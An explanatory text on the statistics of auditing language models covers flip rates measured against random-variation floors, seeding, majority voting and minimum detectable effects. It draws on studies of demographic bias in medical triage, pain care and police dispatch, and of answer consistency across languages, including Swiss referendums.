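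### Reusing the same random numbers

Another way to reduce random variation is to give the sampler the same luck under both conditions. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampler that adds a random number U to the logarithm of each token's probability D and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token t with the largest log Dₜ + Uₜ

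They then reuse the same values of U for the edited text. If the sampler picked "approve" at a probability of 60%, and the edit raises that to 70%, the sampler will pick "approve" again. The choice can change only if another token's probability has risen relative to that of the chosen token.

For a one-token yes-or-no answer, the flip rate then equals the size of the effect instead of being mostly noise. If the chance of a yes rises from 0.4 to 0.5, 10% of answers flip, all from no to yes. With independent runs, 50% would flip, some in each direction. The signed test needs about 70 cases instead of 385. Effects in opposite directions also still show up in the flip rate.

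Most testers of hosted models can't reuse random numbers this precisely and can at best set the same seed. Chatzi and colleagues point out that a shared seed is not enough when the two texts have different numbers of tokens, because the random numbers no longer line up. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested how well shared seeds work, using 24 configurations of 17 models. For several models without step-by-step reasoning, sharing a seed removed at least half of the flips. It made almost no difference for the models that reasoned first, probably because long reasoning soon diverges and the random numbers stop lining up. The provider used in the study did not accept a seed for Claude Haiku 4.5.

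Comparing a flip rate with a floor can also mislead if only one of them was measured with new seeds. In one set of cases, Ministral 3 changed its rating of the patient's pain in 50.5% of reruns with a new seed, which is the floor. Changing the patient's stated race or sex changed 10.1% of ratings when the seed stayed the same, and 50.4% when the seed was new too. The 10.1% figure doesn't show that identity matters less than chance, because it was measured without new random numbers and the floor was measured with them.

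Across all models and outcomes on the study's 50 clinician-written cases, changing both the identity and the seed produced a median of 0.5 percentage points more flips than changing the seed alone. This is compatible with identity having no effect. But for a yes-or-no decision, it is also the increase we would expect if changing the identity shifted the probability of a yes by about 7 percentage points in individual cases, since 0.07² is roughly 0.005.

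### What majority voting removes

Testers sometimes run each prompt several times and keep the most common answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a majority vote over three runs lowered the Claude model's floor from 8.7% to 6.3%. A vote over five runs lowered it to 5.3%, a 39% reduction with an uncertainty range of 18% to 64%. For the four small models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

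Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer and hardly at all when it is close to undecided:

| Chance of a yes in one run | Floor with one run | Floor with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Claude model's answers varied on 21 combinations of case and decision, and 11 of these had yes rates between 30% and 70%, which explains why so much of the floor remained after voting. No odd number of votes will stabilize a decision with a yes rate of exactly 50%. Voting also doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time, and a model that is always wrong in the same way has a floor of zero.

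Voting can also distort the effect the tester wants to measure. With a majority vote over five runs, a rise in the chance of a yes from 40% to 50% becomes a rise from 32% to 50%, while a rise from 10% to 20% becomes a rise from 1% to 6%. The same 10-point effect looks like 18 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Unless the deployed system itself takes a vote, it is better to use the repeated runs to estimate and compare the yes rates under each condition.

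### A procedure for testing and reporting

Bellibatlu and colleagues and the pain study recommend overlapping procedures, which combine as follows:

1. Run every case several times under each condition, in separate conversations. Mix the conditions in random order, because a hosted model can change without notice during a test.
2. Use the settings of the deployed system, and measure the floor again if the model, temperature or reasoning mode changes.
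3. Use the same seed for both prompts in a pair where the service allows it. Send one identical prompt and seed twice to check that the seed works.
4. Report the flip rate for each type of decision beside the floor for that decision, measured under both conditions and with the same treatment of seeds.
5. Test for an overall direction with a signed paired test. Make claims about individual cases only from repeated runs.
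6. State the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected.

Repeated runs quickly increase the number of model calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues needed 800 calls to run 16 cases ten times in a single condition, because each run of the agent involved five calls. Repeating the reference condition is also useful when several groups are compared with it. In part of the pain study, two models recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other identities than for white men. Together, the seven results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all used the same responses for white men, and chance variation in a few of those responses could have produced the whole pattern.

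For the last step, the pain study gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect, meaning the average difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold:

Minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of independent cases and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. With one yes-or-no answer per condition, s = √(flip rate − gap²). If half the answers flip and the gap is 10 points, s is 0.7, so a test with 100 cases can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. If 8% flip and the gap is near zero, the same test can detect gaps down to about 8 points.

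Repeating the same few cases is no substitute for adding new ones. The first part of the pain study had thousands of responses but only six cases, and it couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. A very small minimum detectable effect can also mislead. For Llama 3.3 70B, the formula gave a minimum detectable effect of zero for whether to offer an opioid, because the model offered one every time. Harder cases might have produced some refusals, and the refusal rate could have differed between patients.

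## Reading results for demographic cues

Some hospitals are trying out language models for emergency triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether a patient's gender changes that decision. They took records from a Boston hospital, gave each patient an invented first name, and wrote a second version of each record with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same race. The age, vital signs, symptoms and medication stayed the same. Five models then gave each patient a level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Each model judged 9,346 matched pairs under each of four prompts, and the whole study produced 374,275 answers.

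For aggregate parity, Young and Matthews compared the shares of women and men that a model put in the two most urgent levels. Before testing, they set 5 percentage points as the largest acceptable gap. With the standard prompt, all five models met this limit easily:

| Model | Aggregate gap (points) | Flip rate | Under-triage ratio, women to men | Flip rate with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
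| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |

The under-triage ratio is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level, divided by the number that gave it to the man. Nemotron changed its answer for almost half of the patients, yet its gap was only 0.7 points. DeepSeek changed far fewer answers, but among those it changed, the woman got the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man.

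The flip rate counts some changes that the gap does not. A move from level 3 to level 4 is a flip, but it doesn't change the gap, which depends only on the line between levels 2 and 3. The gap may therefore omit some of Nemotron's flips, but the ratio covers all five levels. Of Nemotron's roughly 4,090 flips, about 1,960 went against the woman and 2,130 against the man. The difference is 1.8% of all pairs, so the flips nearly cancel even across all five levels.

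For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives about 770 flips against women and 360 against men. The difference is 4.4% of pairs, so DeepSeek would pass a 5-point limit on this broader measure too. The ratio of the two counts looks worse than the difference because it leaves out the 88% of patients whose level stayed the same.

DeepSeek also passed a check of whether each level meant the same thing for women and men. Young and Matthews looked up which patients the hospital had admitted, and at every level DeepSeek assigned, the admission rates for women and men were within 1.3 points of each other. But this is weak evidence of fairness, because nearly every patient appears once as a woman and once as a man, usually at the same level, which left little room for the rates to differ.

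### How much of the flipping is random

Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate below 5% as random variation and one above 15% as systematic bias. They measured the baseline rate of random variation only for Gemini, by sending it 500 cases twice at temperature 0. The answers differed in 2 of 499 usable pairs (0.4%), but this test used a different provider's servers than the main test.

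The study does contain a rough floor for the other models, although Young and Matthews don't present it as one. In one of their four prompts, the "blind" condition, they removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced the remaining pronouns with "they". The two versions of a case then have identical text, so any flips must be random. The last column of the table gives the flip rates for this condition.

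By this comparison, Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano respond to the patient's identity, since their flip rates fall sharply when it is removed. DeepSeek's flip rate barely changes, and Mistral's and Nemotron's rise. The comparison is imperfect because a case with no age contains less information, which may make a model's answers less stable. Still, Nemotron's 43.8% can't be read as a measure of gender bias when the model's answers change even more often on identical text.

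DeepSeek's flips still show a real bias. Random flips should go against women and men equally often, as they did in the blind condition, where the ratio was 1.00. When the gender was stated, the ratio was 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). A consistent shift adds only its square to the flip rate, so an effect can be visible in the direction of the flips even when it isn't visible in their number.

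Young and Matthews changed the name and the gender separately to find out what caused the lean. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender wording gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. DeepSeek therefore seems to respond mainly to the stated gender.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of its answers and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the gender makes the model's answers more stable. A simpler explanation is that a change of provider may have flipped some answers by itself, since the follow-up ran on another provider's servers but was apparently compared with answers from the main test.

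### Fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The other two prompts tried to improve the models' decisions. One told the model to judge only clinical severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name. The other asked it to reason step by step. Each entry below gives the flip rate, followed by the aggregate gap in points:

| Model | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
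|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, 2.1 | 11.7%, 0.6 | 11.6%, 0.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%, 0.7 | 48.9%, 0.0 | 63.9%, 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 2.4 | 11.3%, 1.9 | 57.5%, 7.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%, 0.2 | 34.3%, 1.3 | 46.9%, 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%, 0.4 | 38.1%, 2.8 | 46.9%, 2.8 |

With the fairness instruction, Gemini's gap fell by almost three quarters and Nemotron's disappeared, but Gemini flipped as many answers as before and Nemotron flipped more. A developer who looked only at the gap would call the instruction a success for both models.

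The instruction to ignore gender roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews conclude that it made these models more sensitive to gender. That may be true of GPT-4.1-Nano, whose ratio moved from 1.11 to 0.80, meaning it now under-triaged men more often than women. Mistral's flips remained balanced, with a ratio of 1.05, so the instruction may simply have made its answers more random. Distinguishing greater sensitivity from greater randomness would require a new floor, measured with the instruction in place.

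Step-by-step reasoning increased the flip rates of four models and produced the only gap above 5 points among all 20 combinations of model and prompt. It also lowered every model's agreement with the hospital's own triage decisions. Gemini's figures look the best in the table only because it put 93% of patients in level 1, which left little room for flips or a gap. Young and Matthews think listing a patient's risk factors leads models to overestimate urgency. A fault in extracting the answers could produce a similar pattern, since the prompt asked for steps numbered 1 to 4 and the answer was also a single digit.

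Blinding removed DeepSeek's lean against women without reducing its flip rate, which makes sense if most of the flips were random. DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25 when Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age. This doesn't support their claim that age explains part of the original lean, because they compared each stripped case with its original, which still stated a gender. Two stripped versions of one case would be identical whatever the age, so they couldn't differ by gender.

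Blinding also has a limit that matched pairs can't detect. In real use, a woman's record may reveal her sex through a listed contraceptive or the wording of a complaint. Both versions of a test case contain the same record, so the test can't show how a model responds to such clues.

The choice of standard also affected how Young and Matthews judged these prompts. They had planned to test whether any of them reduced the aggregate gap, but they found in a pilot with Gemini and Nemotron that the gap was already within the limit. So they instead tested whether a prompt lowered the flip rate or brought the ratio closer to 1, without reducing agreement with the hospital's decisions by more than 0.05 on weighted Cohen's kappa. They made this change before testing the other three models, and they disclosed it.

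The new criterion is more informative but easier to meet, because success on either measure is enough. Blinding still did not meet it for DeepSeek, because agreement fell from 0.535 to 0.446. Some of that drop may come from removing the patient's age, which is medically relevant.

### Showing that a difference is small

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Young and Matthews addressed this problem in their later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). The audit tested 24 configurations, each consisting of one model with a particular reasoning setting. For each configuration, it compared patients of seven other combinations of race and sex with white men on the same cases.

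Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. Up to about 69 would be expected by chance, and none of the 25 remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. Six remained significant when the correction covered only the seven comparisons for one outcome in one configuration. In all six, a model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

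The audit then used equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible range for a difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. All 574 differences in pain ratings were within 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the models' average pain ratings were close to equal.

The results for opioids are less conclusive. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the audit couldn't establish equivalence for 9 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, or for 16 of the 238 in how often they recommended the high dose. With a margin of 5 points, those numbers rose to 68 and 120. Establishing equivalence for every difference would take a margin of about 16 points, which is large enough to matter to patients.

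The cases also left little room for race or sex to affect the answers. The medical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, depending on the configuration. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the clinician-written cases offered an opioid to white men at least 95% of the time. In a pilot, two of the four models copied the patient's own pain rating whenever the text included it, so they achieved perfect parity without assessing anyone's pain.

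The recommended treatment varied far more between models than between demographic groups. One model recommended the high dose in 6% of its responses for white men, and another in 93%. The same Gemma 3 model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often through a hosted service than on the researchers' own computer, where it ran in compressed form. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model running in a different setup.

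### A 20% change rate without a floor

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reported what looks like much worse behavior. The researchers asked six models 150 questions from a medical exam, with and without an opening phrase that gave the patient's race and sex, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The phrase changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

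The paper doesn't report how often answers change when the question is not edited, although the models ran at temperature 0.7 without fixed seeds. A model that gives its usual answer in 89% of runs would change about 20% of its answers between two runs of the same unedited questions. The researchers kept ten runs of each question, so they may have the data to calculate how many of the changes were random.

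The added phrase sometimes contradicted the question. In one example, "A 45-year-old white male" comes directly before "a 25-year-old woman" with double vision. The model, MedGemma 27B, changed its answer when the added phrase described a white man, and also when it described a woman of any of the three races. With two patients in the text, there is no way to tell what caused the change. Another question was about a study's statistics and had no patient. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed age prevents them from isolating the effects of race and sex, and they call the exercise a stress test.

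Every comparison was between a question with the phrase and the same question without it, so some changes in the answers may come from adding any description at all. Comparing the answers for Black and white patients directly would have been a better test of bias. The paper also doesn't report accuracy for each group, so readers can't calculate an aggregate gap.

The rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM and average 36%. Since each model had the same number of comparisons, this average should match the overall rate of 20.3%, so the two sets of figures must be based on different ways of counting changes.

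Without a baseline for how many answers change when only the seed changes, the 20.3% doesn't contradict the pain audit, in which a new seed alone changed almost as many answers as a new seed and a new patient identity together.

### Subtracting the reverse stereotype

OpenAI dealt with random differences in another way in an early study of ChatGPT. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) examined whether users' names affected the responses they got. In one example, when asked for five simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William.

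This could reflect a stereotype or chance. If the model ignores the name and chooses between the two meanings at random with even odds, Jessica will get childhood education and William engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another 25%. Counting only the first kind of pair would make an unbiased model appear to stereotype a quarter of the time.

The study therefore subtracted one rate from the other. For prompt i, let fᵢ be the rate at which a pair of responses fits a harmful stereotype, and rᵢ the rate at which it would fit if the names were swapped. Over n prompts, the score is:

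H = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − rᵢ)

In the example, the two rates are equal, so the score is zero. The score follows the same idea as the net measure in housing tests. A language model judged the pairs, which let the researchers cover 66 tasks and six OpenAI models.

Harmful stereotypes appeared in around one response in 1,000 on average, and in around one in 100 in the worst cases. Rates were highest in story writing and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested. These results are for models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

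Because the score is a signed average, real effects in opposite directions on different prompts can also cancel out, even within a single task. And it doesn't measure differences that don't involve a stereotype, such as a factual error that appears under only one name.

### Larger differences in unclear cases

Demographic cues can have real effects in opposite directions. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on transcripts of 15 emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail about someone involved, such as Islamic dress, gender or race. The models chose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialized response.

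Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The models almost always gave these the same priority in both versions, and the average size of the shift was 0.015 levels. The other nine calls were less clear, such as reports of someone loitering or an abandoned bag. Their average shift was 0.207 levels, almost 14 times as large. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine calls.

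The average over all 15 calls is 0.13, which describes neither kind of call well. It also depends on which calls the testers included. Adding 15 more violent emergencies would cut the average to about 0.07 without making any model fairer.

Among the unclear calls, the same kind of cue could raise the priority of one and lower that of another. In English, Islamic dress or a Muslim name added an average of 0.385 priority levels to a call about a man who left a bag at a subway station. A similar cue lowered a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233 levels, so the average change across the two calls is only 0.076. Most of the decrease in the monument call came from a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered it by 1.667 levels.

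Guey and colleagues report average shifts, not how many individual answers flipped, so a small average shift could still hide changes that cancel out. Their religion and race tests also compared cases that included a description with cases that had none. Calling the suspect "a Black man" may affect the priority partly because it gives the police something to look for. A neutral detail, such as the color of his jacket, would have been a useful control.

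The overall averages in *EQUITRIAGE* also hide differences between groups of patients. DeepSeek's overall ratio was 2.15, but among patients with chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and only 10 against the man. If chest pain made up about an eighth of the pairs, as the study's balanced sampling suggests, the difference was about 7% of the chest-pain pairs, which would exceed a 5-point limit that DeepSeek passes overall. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over, so its overall ratio of 1.34 understates the problem for older women.

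Adding information can reduce such differences. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), six models acted as school counselors and answered questions about students on a scale from 1 to 4. The descriptions of students ranged from a bare label, such as "a low-income student", to grades and attendance figures. Answers for each group differed from those for an unlabeled "student" by an average of 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

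When given only a label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of the unlabeled student and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above, a gap of almost a full point on a scale that spans three. More information didn't help every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated the labeled students 0.29 points higher on average than the unlabeled student when it had figures for ordinary grades and attendance.

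Random variation could also explain some of the reduction from 0.19 to 0.07. It makes the average size of a difference positive even when the model treats all groups the same, and answers may vary more when the description is vague. Adamczyk and colleagues repeated runs for only one model, with the shortest descriptions. The results correlated at 0.89 between runs, but a correlation doesn't show how often individual answers changed.

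More information sometimes reversed a difference instead of shrinking it. One question was whether a student's problems came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the description was vague but positive, the models' answers were 0.25 points less sympathetic to immigrant students than to the unlabeled student. When it listed average grades and attendance, they were 0.30 points more sympathetic. Averaging these two results would leave a difference of less than 0.03 points, although the label affected the answers in both cases.

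Comparing each group with an unlabeled student can also be misleading. When teachers described a student in vague and negative terms, the models rated Black boys 0.56 points higher for gifted programs than the unlabeled student, and Asian girls 0.52 points higher. The two groups differ by only 0.04 points, so most of the effect seems to come from mentioning a group at all, though either figure alone would suggest a large bias in favor of one group.

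## Reading results across languages

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended twelve benchmarks to 61 languages. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of them, the general knowledge exam MMLU, averaged 70.0%, only 2.3 points below its score in English. But the option it chose on each question matched its English choice only 69.7% of the time. Some of those mismatches would probably occur if the model were tested twice in English, and others come from translation errors. Even so, a table of accuracy by language would not show that about 30% of the answers had changed.

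Studies of factual knowledge define consistency in different ways. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and in Finnish. It gets 60 right in both languages, 15 only in English, 15 only in Finnish and 10 in neither, and it gives the same wrong answer to four of those 10. Its accuracy is 75% in both languages. Han and colleagues count matching answers whether or not they are correct, which gives 64%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, divide the number of facts a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one, which gives 60/90, or 67%. Their measure ignores shared mistakes and falls when accuracy differs between the languages. A model that gets 80 facts right in English and 40 in Finnish can't score above 50%, even if it gets all 40 right in English too.

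Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages and also had them translate the names in each fact. The better a model translated the names between two languages, the more consistent its answers were across those languages, with correlations above 0.7 for the subject of the fact (such as "France" in a question about its capital). A model may therefore have learned a fact about France but fail to connect it with the Japanese name for France. The correlation doesn't prove this, because more training text in a language would improve both translation and recall.

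Individual questions can also become easier or harder in translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models of under 20 billion parameters a set of math problems in 11 languages and part of MMLU in seven. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that, on average, 48.3% of the math problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were easier or harder than in English. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

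Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose the most informative half of the math problems. That half ranked models in another language in nearly the same order as the full set did, with a median correlation of 0.95. Total scores alone would not have revealed this. Testers can also compare results question by question to find faulty items. If many models fail a question only in Swahili, the tester should check the translation before blaming a particular model.

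### How accuracy affects agreement

A model that is always right is also always consistent, so better models tend to agree with themselves more often across languages even if their remaining mistakes have nothing in common. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, correct for this with a relative of Cohen's kappa that estimates chance agreement from accuracy. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and C answer options, it is:

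Expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (C − 1)

The first term covers questions the model gets right in both languages, and the second covers questions where it gives the same wrong answer in both. For GPT-4o on MMLU, which has four options, the formula gives about 53% agreement if the answers in the two languages are unrelated. The observed 69.7% is about a third of the way from that figure to complete agreement.

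Mishra and colleagues applied their measure to eight small open models in 20 languages. Agreement still rose with model size after the correction, and it was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. But the formula treats every question as equally difficult. If some questions are easy in every language, a model will score above chance even when its answers in one language are unrelated to its answers in another.

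Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, avoid that assumption by comparing two methods of answering the same questions. They sort every pair of answers by whether both are right, one is right or both are wrong. Here is an invented example:

| | Share of pairs, old method | Share of pairs, new method | Agreement, old method |
|---|---|---|---|
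| Both right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| One right | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 10% | 25% |

Under the old method, answers agree in 50% + 5% = 55% of pairs. To find out how much agreement better accuracy alone would produce, the tester combines the new method's shares with the old method's agreement rates:

Expected agreement = Σ (new share of each row × old agreement in that row)

This gives 70% + 2.5% = 72.5%. If the new method actually reaches 75%, accuracy explains all but 2.5 points of the improvement.

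In the real test, the old method was to ask each question in its own language. The new method was to have the model work through the question in several languages and combine the results, which raised accuracy from about 55% to just over 70%. Agreement across languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. The gain in accuracy alone would be expected to raise agreement to 68.1%, so it accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the other 6 points are extra consistency. At the same level of correctness, the odds that two answers matched were about 2.4 times as high as with the old method. Diskind and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but these are probably too small, because the standard tests treat pairs as independent even though one fact can supply dozens of them.

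Two right answers nearly always match, and a right answer almost never matches a wrong one. Apart from errors by the model that judged the answers, the 6 points of extra consistency must therefore come from pairs in which both answers are wrong. This is plausible, since a model that consults the same languages every time is likely to reach the same wrong answer every time. A developer can find and fix such mistakes more easily, but a bilingual user who checks an answer by asking again in another language will be falsely reassured.

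Agreement can also be high because a model is bad at the task. In one MuBench test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, was right 32.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet its answers in different languages matched 86.2% of the time. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and its answers matched 74.6%. The small model probably gave nearly every question the same label, much as the lender's Model 3 rejected nearly every application.

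Han and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was more accurate than Gemma 3 27B on two very hard exams but less consistent across languages, and they took this as a sign that GPT-4o's knowledge overlaps less between languages. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4o responded to written instructions in each language, while the researchers scored Gemma by which answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the text. A model biased toward a certain kind of option may choose the same one in every language even if it has no knowledge of the subject.

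### Adding more languages

MuBench's questions began in English, but for *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), teams in eight Asian countries wrote questions about their own cultures in local languages. They then had a language model translate the questions into English and checked the translations. The set has 27,000 questions in ten languages, as text, speech or text with a picture. Most need several steps of reasoning.

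On questions about Mongolia, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in Mongolian and English 65.2% of the time, and every open model did so less than half the time. Averaged over all the models and countries, answers matched across languages 48% of the time.

Singapore has four official languages, so its questions show how agreement changes as more languages are compared. English answers matched Malay answers 64.2% of the time, Tamil answers 60.6% and Chinese answers 55.2%. But no model gave the same answer in all four languages more than 45% of the time, and the highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions with pictures.

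If the other three languages matched English independently of one another, all four would agree on only about 21% of questions (0.642 × 0.606 × 0.552). A result near 45% is more than twice that, which suggests that the disagreements are concentrated in the same questions.

When a model answers differently in English and another language, the English answer is sometimes the worse one. Models did better in English than in low-resource languages such as Mongolian, but the advantage shrank or disappeared for Chinese and Japanese. GPT-4o scored 71.4% on text questions about Korea in Korean and 68.8% in English. Zheng and colleagues explain that local terms may be rare or ambiguous in English text, as with a Uyghur ancestral lineage that has no standard English name. Measuring every language by its agreement with English would count some correct answers as failures.

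Matching correct answers don't prove that the model had the relevant knowledge either. Zheng and colleagues asked models to explain their choices and compared the explanations with the knowledge each question required. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, 5% to 20% of correct answers came with an explanation that contradicted or omitted that knowledge. A model can eliminate the same implausible options in two languages and then pick the correct answer by luck in both.

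### Forty-eight Swiss referendums in four languages

Political questions have no answer key, so accuracy can't explain why a model's answers agree across languages. Swiss federal referendums are unusually good test material because the government publishes a booklet on each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. A tester can therefore use official texts instead of machine translations.

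Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. The main test used only the short summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes in German, so Barmettler left it out of the main comparison. The results for the other eight were:

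| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
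| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Command A approved half of the proposals in both German and French, but it gave the same answer in all four languages on only 37 of the 48 votes. Its yes counts in Italian and Romansh differ by seven, so the counts alone imply at least seven of its 11 inconsistent votes. DeepSeek is a clearer case of similar yes rates with inconsistent answers. Its rates are all within 6 points of each other, yet its answer depended on the language in nine votes. GPT-5.4 changed its answer on only one vote.

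McNemar's tests on every pair of languages, corrected for multiple comparisons, found significant differences only for Llama and Mistral, so Command A and DeepSeek pass by that standard. With 48 votes, though, the tests could detect only large differences.

Grok and Qwen have the same consistency, but Grok's is much less impressive. Since Grok rejects nearly everything, its answers would usually match even if they were unrelated. The chance that four unrelated answers agree is the product of the four yes rates plus the product of the four no rates:

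Grok: (0.06 × 0.17 × 0.10 × 0.13) + (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87) ≈ 61%

Qwen: (0.45 × 0.52 × 0.51 × 0.46) + (0.55 × 0.48 × 0.49 × 0.54) ≈ 12%

Qwen's 83.3% is about 81% of the way from its chance level to perfect agreement, while Grok's is only about 57%. Grok changed its answer on eight votes. It approved only three proposals in German, so it can't have approved more than three in all four languages. It therefore approved at most 11 proposals in at least one language, and at least eight of those lost its support in another.

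Barmettler dropped refusals before calculating consistency, so a vote with three matching answers and one refusal counts as consistent. This raises Mistral's consistency score, because it refused 42% of the votes in Romansh. It approved about 23 of the roughly 28 votes it answered in Romansh, but only eight of all 48 in German, so at least 15 of its Romansh answers must differ from its German ones. If a refusal counted as a different answer, Mistral's consistency would be at most about 27%, not 50%.

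The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for Command A's 77.1% runs from about 63% to 87%, so its rank relative to Grok or DeepSeek means little. Each model saw each prompt once, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the study does not measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. The closest substitute is a comparison of three versions of the booklet text, from the summary to the full arguments. Models gave the same answer to all three on 81% to 96% of votes. Agreement across languages is far below that range for Llama and Mistral, but only just below it for Command A.

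Two other factors could have made answers more alike across languages. The title and date of each vote stayed in German in every version. Models may also have memorized the results from their training data, and a memorized result is the same in any language. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss majority on 97.9% of the proposals, so memorization may partly explain its consistency. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referendums held after a model's release, but for Command A and Llama this check covered only eight votes each.

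Barmettler's results give no reason to treat the differences between languages as adaptation to local opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, so Barmettler tested whether the models' answers in the two languages differed on the same proposals that divided the cantons. The test found no significant relationship (correlation −0.23, p = 0.11), though it had only about a 55% chance of detecting a moderate correlation.

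The study also shows that average political stance can mislead. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates answer before elections, and their answers were closest to those of left-wing and centrist parties. On the referendums, most of the models' answers were closest to the positions of center and center-right parties, perhaps because models answer more cautiously when a proposal is concrete. In German, Grok rejected 91% of proposals for progressive change and 94% of those for conservative change. These rates are similar because Grok rejected almost every proposal, so they are not good evidence that it is even-handed.

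### The same overall stance, different views on single policies

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, compared models' average stances in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Their 239 statements came from European websites that help voters choose a party. Of 15 models, they kept the six that were reasonably stable when the prompt wording changed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B.

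On an overall left-to-right scale, answers in none of the other languages differed significantly from those in English. On environmental protection, however, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were significantly more favorable than those in English. Answers in Spanish were also somewhat less supportive of law and order, though this difference could be due to chance. The overall score covers eight policy areas, so a shift in one of them barely changes it.

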